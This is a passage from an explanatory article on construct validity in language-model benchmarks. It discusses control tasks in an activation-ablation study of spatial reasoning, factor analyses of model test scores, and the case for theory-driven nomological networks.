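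These problems make the study weak evidence against a single underlying skill. A stronger test would present both tasks in two formats, such as images and written descriptions, and check whether scores group by task or by format.

### A control for each rival explanation

More controls can help even when there is only one test of the skill, if each control addresses a specific alternative explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, which studies whether models trained on images use something visual when they reason about space from text alone.

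They compared a model's average internal activity when it processed text with its average activity when it processed images. The difference between the two averages defines a direction in the space of possible activity. They then gave the model text-only questions and removed the part of its activity along that direction:

new activity = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the activity and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If accuracy falls on spatial questions but not on others, the model was using that part of its activity for spatial reasoning. The effect sizes are changes in one model's accuracy rather than gaps between target and control scores, but controls are chosen the same way.

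One rival explanation is that the direction carries visual content of any kind. To test this, the battery varies spatial demand and visual content independently. In the critical questions, which are visual but not spatial, the model reads a description of a scene and recalls the objects' colours and materials. Logic puzzles and similar questions are neither visual nor spatial. Another possibility is that the model does worse on spatial questions because they take more steps. To control for this, the battery includes questions in which the model tracks the colours of objects through 3 to 12 repaintings, whereas the perspective questions describe one fixed scene.

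The table gives accuracy before and after the removal for two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL. Each question has four options, so chance accuracy is 25%. The percentages in brackets show the share of above-chance accuracy that each model lost.

| Task | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking, easy | 59.3 → 27.3 (93%) | 54 → 32 (76%) |
| Perspective taking, hard | 68.7 → 26.0 (98%) | 62 → 36 (70%) |
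| Recalling colours and materials | 100 → 96 (5%) | 100 → 29 (95%) |
| Tracking colours, 3 changes | 100 → 79.3 (28%) | |
| Tracking colours, 5 changes | 100 → 71.3 (38%) | |
| Tracking colours, 8 changes | 99.3 → 55.3 (59%) | |
| Tracking colours, 12 changes | 96 → 44 (73%) | |

In the smaller model, removing the direction eliminated nearly all of the ability to answer perspective questions and left colour recall almost intact. The number of steps cannot be the main reason, since the perspective questions involve no changes to track. But the drop in performance on colour tracking grows steadily with the number of changes, so the direction also matters for long tasks that aren't spatial.

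Removing random directions instead changed perspective scores by at most 4 points, so general damage is not the cause. The models still gave complete answers to about 99% of the perspective questions. But on mental rotation, the larger model's rate of complete answers fell from 77% to 40%, which accounts for part of its drop in accuracy from 78% to 23%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore rely mainly on perspective taking.

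Difficulty is harder to rule out. The smaller model started at 100% on colour recall and at 59% to 69% on perspective taking, so it could have become worse at recall without losing many points. Chameleon-7B, an older open model, is useful here because it started at only 38% on recall and rose to 44%, while its score on a navigation task fell. In a regression across seven tasks that adjusted for starting accuracy, scores fell more on tasks that were more spatial in six of seven models. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the one given the colour-tracking control.

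In the larger model, accuracy fell even more on colour recall than on perspective taking. Three random directions left recall at 100%, so the drop was not general damage either. Logic puzzles about liars barely changed, from 58% to 56%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the direction has a wider role in the larger model and call it "vision-shaped", not spatial. Without the recall control, they would have had no reason to doubt that the direction was spatial in both models.

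In the doll example, one extra control could be a question about whether there is a box between the two mugs, which tests spatial reasoning without a viewer. Another could be a three-step question about colours. If a model passed both and still failed the doll question, neither poor spatial reasoning in general nor the number of steps would be a good explanation.

### Estimating general competence from many tests

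Adjusting for a single noisy control leaves some general competence in the residual. The average of several controls measures general competence better because their errors partly cancel. If controls correlate with each other at 0.5 purely because of general competence, one control measures it with a reliability of 0.5, and the average of ten does so with a reliability of 0.91.

Latent-variable models refine this idea. A latent variable is one that researchers infer from test scores because they can't observe it directly. With one general and one specific ability, the model is:

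test score = a × general competence + b × specific skill + error

The researchers estimate the weights a and b for each test from the correlations across AI models. The error term, which principal component analysis lacks, accounts for quirks of a single test, such as confusing instructions.

Kearns, in a master's thesis at Oxford, describes two early uses of this approach on language models. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models in 2023 and found three abilities. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a general factor explaining 65.6% of the variance. Kearns suspects that such a factor mostly reflects a model's size.

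To test this, Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of text puzzles, which include detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis, one general factor explained 72% of the variance the tests shared. Kearns then let each model's number of parameters influence every factor, and replaced the straight line between factors and scores with an S-shaped curve that allows for guessing. With these changes, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for model size.

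Other results in the thesis count against this conclusion. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve broke up the dominant factor and size had little to do with it. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. The analysis also lets factors correlate, so general competence may appear in those correlations even when no single factor dominates.

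Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.156, versus 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The improvement over principal components is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from one of the 19 tasks. The much larger error for size alone is better evidence that scores on other tests contain information about competence that size does not.

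All 19 tasks are multiple choice, so the factors may partly reflect skill at that format, as in the invented table. The models are also not fully independent. They have only 64 distinct architectures, and many are probably modified copies of others. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 to remove near-duplicates, whereas Kearns excluded only models with missing results.

When ranking models on perspective taking, adjusting for a general factor could work better than adjusting for one depth score. The depth question is still needed to explain a failure, because a model may do well on text puzzles but fail to detect the mugs, and an estimate based on those puzzles would not reveal this.

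### Why correlations need a theory

Almost any group of tests will suggest some name to researchers who label a factor after seeing which tests depend on it. Kearns's second factor is strongest on detecting sarcasm, recognising humorous misspellings of names and judging causes. Kearns describes these tasks as requiring "semantic intuition", but nothing in the analysis predicted that they would belong together.

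Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should start with a theory, called a nomological network, that defines a skill by how it should relate to particular tasks and to other skills. Cronbach and Meehl introduced this idea in 1955. After setting out the network, researchers build tests for the tasks in it and check whether the correlations match it.

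Freiesleben prefers this to two other accounts of validity. On the causal account, a test is valid only if the skill exists and causes differences in scores, but it is unclear what it would mean for reasoning to exist inside a language model. On the inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of the scores. Freiesleben objects that this gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

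For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests starting with a well-supported theory of human abilities, because people will interpret the word as they do when it describes humans. In that theory, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Kearns objects to applying human theories to models, because models have properties that people don't, such as performance that improves predictably with size. Ilić and Gignac tried to group language tests by such a theory, but the grouping did not fit.

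But that failure was possible only because they had specified the grouping in advance, which is why a theory can be useful even if it is wrong about models. Its predictions do need to allow for general competence. If nearly all scores correlate, a theory can't realistically require zero correlation between reasoning and emotional intelligence. It should instead predict that they correlate less strongly than two reasoning tests do.

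For perspective taking, a network might predict that tests with dolls, photographs of people and text descriptions correlate strongly. It might also predict that Level 2 questions, about how things look from another position, correlate more with mental rotation than Level 1 questions do. These predictions would give a designer specific tests to include, unlike a request for "more controls".

If the predictions fail, either the theory or the tests may be wrong. Freiesleben recommends doubting the tests first, since benchmark design is still immature. That seems right for the triangles, because reversing the stills hardly changed the scores. But researchers who always blame the tests can never learn that the theory is wrong. They can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which checks a test must pass, such as lower scores when the stills are out of order. If tests that pass these checks still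 give conflicting results, the researchers can then revise the theory.
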